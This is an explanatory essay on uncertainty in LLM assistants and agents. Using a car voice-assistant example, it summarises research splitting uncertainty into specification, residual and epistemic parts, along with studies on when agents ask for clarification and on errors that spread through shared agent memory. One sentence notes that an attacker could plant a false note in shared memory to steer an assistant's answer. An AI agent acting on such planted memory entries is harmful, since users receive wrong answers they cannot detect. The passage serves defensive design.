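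Suppose the German car also has a voice assistant built on a language model, and the driver asks, "How fast can I go on country roads?" The general limit outside towns is 100 km/h, but it is 80 km/h for a car towing a trailer. The microphone works and the model may have learned both rules, but the driver hasn't said whether the car is towing a trailer.

### What is different from reading signs

Developers can search the recogniser's 39,209 training images for a yellow diamond, but companies often don't disclose what their language models were trained on. The training text is also so vast that most questions resemble something in it, which makes "unseen" hard to define. A few cases are still clear, such as events after training or the contents of a user's private files.

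The assistant's answers are also open-ended. The recogniser spreads its probability over 43 classes, but the assistant could say "100", "100 km/h" or "a hundred", and this variation in wording would raise an entropy calculated over exact wordings even if the assistant had no doubt about the answer. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers that imply each other and measuring the spread over the groups.

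Many language models now work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web search or a booking form. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on uncertainty still concentrates on single questions and needs to move to agents. It lists several obstacles, including the variety of sources of uncertainty, how uncertainty changes during an interaction, and a lack of detailed benchmarks.

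### A separate term for the request

The entropy split would treat the missing trailer as aleatoric uncertainty, since no amount of training data would reveal whether this driver has one. But the driver could settle the matter with one word. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, therefore divide the aleatoric part in two. They assume that the user has a complete request in mind, called the intent, and that the model receives only part of it. This gives three terms, each with its own response:

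- **Specification uncertainty** is how much the best possible prediction would improve, on average, if the model knew the intent. If it is high, the model should ask.
- **Residual aleatoric uncertainty** is what would remain, on average, after the model learned the intent. Neither asking nor training reduces it, so the model can only avoid it by declining to answer.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** is how far the model falls short of the best possible prediction from the request as it stands. A better model would reduce it.

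To estimate the terms, another language model first writes several possible clarifications of the request. Each member of an ensemble then answers under each clarification. Let q_mk be the prediction of member m under clarification k, q_m that member's average over the clarifications, and q the average over all the members. Then

H(q) = average of H(q_mk) + average of D(q_mk‖q_m) + average of D(q_m‖q),

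where H is entropy and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The terms on the right are the residual aleatoric, specification and epistemic parts, in that order.

Here are three questions to an assistant that uses two models. For each question, the total uncertainty is 1 bit.

| Driver's question | The models' predictions | Residual | Specification | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast can I go on country roads? | Both: 100 without a trailer, 80 with one (equally likely) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
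| Will the next traffic light be red when I get there? | Both: 50/50, however the question is reworded | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does the next village have a charging point? | One "yes", one "no" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entropy split gives identical results for the first two questions, although only the first is worth a question to the driver.

The terms can also occur together. Suppose the second model has not learned the trailer rule and outputs "100" in either case. The first model's average prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and the second's has an entropy of 0, so the specification term is their mean, 0.5 bits. The average prediction over both models is 75/25, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The remaining 0.31 bits are epistemic.

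In this case, the specification term overstates the immediate benefit of asking. If the driver says there is no trailer, no uncertainty remains. If there is one, the two models give opposite answers and the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. The average after asking is 0.5 bits, a reduction of 0.31 rather than the 0.5 given by the specification term. Vashurin and colleagues also derive another estimate that averages the models first, which gives 0.31 here. Either way, the assistant needs to look up the rule as well as ask about the trailer.

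Records of questions and answers are not enough to separate specification uncertainty from residual uncertainty. If the right answer to the country road question has been 100 half the time and 80 the other half, we cannot tell from the records whether the drivers' circumstances explain the difference. The method therefore depends on the model that proposes the clarifications. If that model never proposes a clarification about trailers, the specification term is zero and the assistant confidently answers "100".

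### Which term helps with which decision?

Vashurin and colleagues tested the terms on two sets of text questions. For the first, they took 1,000 passages, each with a question, and deleted the sentences that contained the answer. The second has 1,141 ambiguous questions and 830 unambiguous ones, without passages. The researchers used three ensembles, two made of fine-tuned copies of a single small model and one made of four different models. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote five clarifications for each input, and every ensemble member gave ten answers under each clarification.

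The table shows the percentage of the time each score ranked a case with the problem above one without it. Guessing would give 50%. The ranges cover the three ensembles, and the last column gives results for ordinary total uncertainty, calculated without clarifications.

| Problem to detect | Specification | Residual | Epistemic | Ordinary total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts in a passage | 77–79 | 54–58 | 52–53 | 73–78 |
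| Ambiguous question | 60–67 | 51–54 | 44–55 | 49–50 |
| Wrong answer about a full passage | 55–66 | 71–75 | 61–67 | 75–78 |
| Wrong answer to an unambiguous question | 53–72 | 72–81 | 54–68 | 77–84 |

The specification term worked as intended most clearly on ambiguous questions, where the ordinary total was no better than guessing. Even there, with a score of 60 to 67, it would lead an assistant to often ask for clarification unnecessarily and miss many ambiguous questions. For missing facts, it beat the ordinary total by only 1 to 5 percentage points. The residual term was usually the best of the three terms at predicting wrong answers, but the ordinary total beat it with every ensemble. A developer who only wants to know when to distrust an answer therefore gains nothing from the split.

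The specification term also worked best for detecting hidden parts of images and missing facts in spoken passages. It does not need an ensemble, whereas the epistemic term is always zero with a single model. With any of the four different models alone, the specification term scored 77 to 78 on missing facts.

The evidence is weakest for the epistemic term. Because "unseen" is hard to define for language models, the researchers tested the term on an ensemble of 20 image classifiers, which had to distinguish ordinary photographs from pictures such as drawings and sculptures. When a mask hid a small part of each image, the epistemic and residual terms both scored about 86. The epistemic term was clearly better, at 64 against 46, only when the mask was large enough to cover the whole object in the ordinary photographs.

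These tests measured whether the scores detect a problem, not whether acting on the scores helps. The ensembles answered 87% to 92% of questions correctly with the full passage and 31% to 36% after the deletions. Averaging over guessed clarifications raised accuracy to only 46% or 47%, so guessing is a poor substitute for the missing facts.

On the set without passages, guessed clarifications raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points for ambiguous questions and by 6 to 10 for unambiguous ones. The similar gain on questions that needed no clarification suggests that GPT-5.6 Luna was also supplying the smaller models with facts. Some of the apparent benefit of clarifying may therefore come from consulting a stronger model.

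### Do the old names still make sense when a model can ask?

Kirchhof and colleagues, who doubted in a 2025 paper that anyone could split uncertainty exactly, also argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" lose their meaning in a conversation. Suppose the driver has asked about country roads. Given that question alone, the uncertainty about the answer is irreducible and therefore aleatoric. But the assistant could ask about a trailer, which makes the same uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. If the driver doesn't know, the uncertainty becomes irreducible again until the assistant thinks of another question or a place to look for information.

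They add that researchers disagree about the terms even when the input is fixed. Suppose a model has narrowed the probability of "yes" to either 0 or 1 but cannot determine which. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models would say it is at its maximum. Those who define it by the number of plausible models left would put it near the minimum, because only two remain. A third group measures distance from the training data, so their answer would depend on how many similar examples the data contains.

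Their alternative has three parts:

- **Underspecification uncertainty** covers what the user has not said, which may be the task itself or a detail. The release date of the first Harry Potter film, for example, depends on the country. They cite a study that found such ambiguities in 56% of test questions drawn from Google searches.
- **Interactive learning** means choosing follow-up questions that help with the current request. Unlike active learning, it does not aim to improve the model for later users.
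- **Output uncertainty** is the doubt that remains in the answer. They want models to explain it in words, including which possibilities remain, why, and what would settle the matter.

The third part may make a question unnecessary. "100, or 80 with a trailer" answers the driver completely and takes less time than asking. An agent that sets the car's speed has to pick one number, so a system may need to ask about the same ambiguity when it acts but not when it only talks. Kirchhof and colleagues warn against both a model that asks questions until the user loses interest and one that covers every possibility in a long, vague answer.

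The best reply is that the two terms were always relative to the information available, just as the uncertainty about the smeared digits was irreducible only with the existing camera. Vashurin and colleagues attribute this argument to Sale and colleagues, who defended the distinction in May 2026. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes a similar argument. *JUCAL* responds to Kirchhof and colleagues by stressing the connections between the competing definitions. In its account, knowing the true probability of every answer would leave only aleatoric uncertainty.

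This reply defends the meaning of the words but not the practice of giving an agent two numbers. A recogniser on the road cannot obtain much new information, so its developers can fix the information level once. An agent can ask, search, call a tool or wait, each of which would reduce a different part of its uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and argues that the standard epistemic measure is inconsistent with defining epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind. The trailer question shows one way the measure can miss reducible uncertainty, since the driver can remove all of it even though the models never disagreed.

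Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the old terms are still useful during training, particularly for choosing which examples to label, and that plain numbers are better than explanations when the recipient is another program. Vashurin and colleagues' split fits this compromise because it keeps the older framework and adds a version of the underspecification that Kirchhof and colleagues wanted to measure.

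### Can an agent tell when to ask?

The three-term estimate takes a lot of computation. With four models, five clarifications and ten answers each, the models generate 200 answers per question, and every model then calculates the probability of every distinct answer under every clarification. An agent that did this at each of 30 steps would generate 6,000 answers. Many commercial models also don't provide word probabilities.

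Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried an approach that needs much less computation. At each step, the agent gives a number for its confidence in its next action and another for its uncertainty about the request. If that uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent asks for clarification. Matsnev tested this with five language models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail such as the colour of a shirt or the place to put a mug. An agent that asked about one of these incomplete tasks received the full instruction.

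The comparison used the F1 score, which here is lowered by both missed gaps and unnecessary questions. On the household tasks, agents that separated the causes of uncertainty had an average F1 score 73% higher than agents that gave only one confidence number, and 36% higher than agents that also kept their earlier confidence numbers in memory.

The absolute scores were less impressive, with an average F1 of 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks. An agent that asked on every task would have scored 0.67 on both, because it would have caught every incomplete task and half its questions would have been necessary. The models also differed greatly. In the shopping test, GLM-4.7 asked on 83% of the incomplete tasks and GPT-5.1 on only 11%. These models are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may judge requests better.

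Asking did not lead to more completed tasks overall. Averaged over five test sets, including three without deliberate gaps, agents with one confidence number succeeded 28.6% of the time, and those with two succeeded 27.0% of the time. Matsnev attributes this to agents spending their effort debating whether the request was complete. With about 2,500 runs per method, the difference may also be partly due to chance. The agents also remained overconfident. With GPT-5.1, their average confidence in their actions exceeded their success rate on every test set.

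Kirchhof and colleagues also consider training models on records of good conversations. They think this could work for standard exchanges, such as filling in a customer service form. But a model that copies the usual questions may ask for information the user has already given.

### How one agent's mistake becomes another's input

*Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems* (Vaidhyanathan, Villegas and colleagues, 2026) describes how an error can spread between agents that share a task and a memory. One agent invents an intermediate result and stores it. A second agent retrieves it and uses it to set the inputs of a tool. The tool works correctly, but its inputs are based on a false result, and checking either agent separately would not reveal the whole chain.

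In the car, a trip-planning agent might have written "no trailer" into the memory without checking. The voice assistant would then read the note, treat the driver's question as complete, and answer "100". Its specification uncertainty would have disappeared only because another agent guessed. An attacker could cause the same result by planting the note.

Asking several agents gives little protection if they all read the same note from shared memory, just as extra frames do not help when dirt on a sign appears in every one. If each of three agents is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% when all the errors come from the shared note.

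Vaidhyanathan and colleagues sort the ways in which two uncertainties can combine into four categories:

- **Independence:** neither affects the other.
- **Dominance:** one outweighs the other. For example, an agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but enlarging that limit achieves little if its stored information is out of date.
- **Augmentation:** each makes the other worse. For example, requests to a language model vary in length and so do its answers, and together these variations make the slowest responses much slower.
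- **Conflict:** they have contradictory effects on the system.

The category affects the choice of remedy. Under dominance, developers should address the stronger source first, for example by refreshing the memory. Under augmentation, they should try to stop one source from amplifying the other. Each remedy has drawbacks. An ensemble, for instance, may make predictions more reliable but needs more computing and responds more slowly. Combining remedies may also cause problems that none of them causes alone. The researchers illustrate this proposal with three use cases, in which they assigned the categories by argument. They do not yet provide a way to measure which category applies to a running system.

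### Keeping a record of each doubt

*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) proposes managing uncertainties the way a software team manages bug reports. Its example is a group of agents that interprets echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) for patients of all ages. A triage agent may treat a heart rate of 140 as an emergency while a paediatric agent classifies it as normal for a newborn. One agent may also drop an important detail when it summarises a patient's data for the next agent.

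They distinguish uncertainty due to limited knowledge from uncertainty inherent in the world or the system, and call the latter "ontological". This is closer to aleatoric uncertainty than to what Gansch and Adee call ontological uncertainty, whose example is a third planet that nobody knew about.

The framework has four mechanisms. *Representation* gives each doubt a record of its type, the evidence, the associated risk and an expiry time, with links to the doubts it depends on and the doubts it affects. *Identification* creates these records when, for example, a measurement is missing or two agents disagree. *Evolution* updates them as evidence arrives. *Adaptation* changes what the system does, for example by requiring a check with another tool or reducing the agents' freedom to act.

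A record can pass through six states. Suppose a newborn's scan lacks a blood flow measurement, and the agents assign 72% confidence to a heart defect. A completeness check finds the gap (detected), and an agent records that it affects the diagnosis (characterised). The system requests another scan (mitigated). If the new scan supplies the measurement, this settles the doubt (resolved). If it doesn't and the risk remains high, the system passes the decision to a cardiologist (escalated). If someone decides on treatment without the measurement, the record shows that they accepted the remaining doubt (expired).

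Zhang and colleagues would involve a person when expert agents still disagree, when the data still has a serious gap, or when a decision has major safety, legal or ethical consequences. The person should see the evidence on both sides and the system's assumptions, not just an approve button. This addresses a weakness of the constant confirmation requests discussed earlier, but how well it works would depend on how often the system asks for input.

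The abstract mentions improved reliability, but the paper reports no experiment and leaves implementation to future work. Its most useful idea is probably the links between records. If the trip-planning agent's "no trailer" turned out to be false, the links would lead to every answer that relied on it. But someone has to create a record first, and an invented fact that every agent accepts would not trigger the usual checks, so developers would need to record where each stored fact came from even when no agent doubts it.

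### Choosing a response

The table links the likely causes of doubt to responses. The last column gives the evidence from these studies that a score can identify when each response is needed.

| Cause of doubt | Example in the car | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request omits something the user knows | Trailer not mentioned | Clarify, or give both answers | Moderate for single questions; mixed for agents |
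| The model lacks a recent or private fact | A limit that changed last week | Retrieve information | Only proposed |
| A tool or stored note is unreliable | An old map | Use another tool; refresh the memory | Only proposed |
| The outcome is open even for a clear request | Whether a light will be red | Give the odds or decline | The residual term predicts errors, but total uncertainty does so better |
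| Agents still disagree and the stakes are high | Whether the car can safely tow a heavy load | Defer to a person | Only proposed |
| The model often gets this kind of question wrong | Trailer rules | Retrain | Epistemic term tested on image classifiers |

Retraining is the only one of these responses that cannot help with the current request, so an agent needs one of the others. An assistant that doesn't know the trailer rule can look it up now, and the developers can decide later whether the mistake is common enough to justify retraining.

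Identifying the cause also leaves some choice about where to get the missing information. The driver knows whether there is a trailer, but the car's towing socket may also be able to detect when one is plugged in. Checking the socket takes almost no time and doesn't distract the driver. If it detects nothing, there may be no trailer or the plug may be loose, and asking the driver would settle which.
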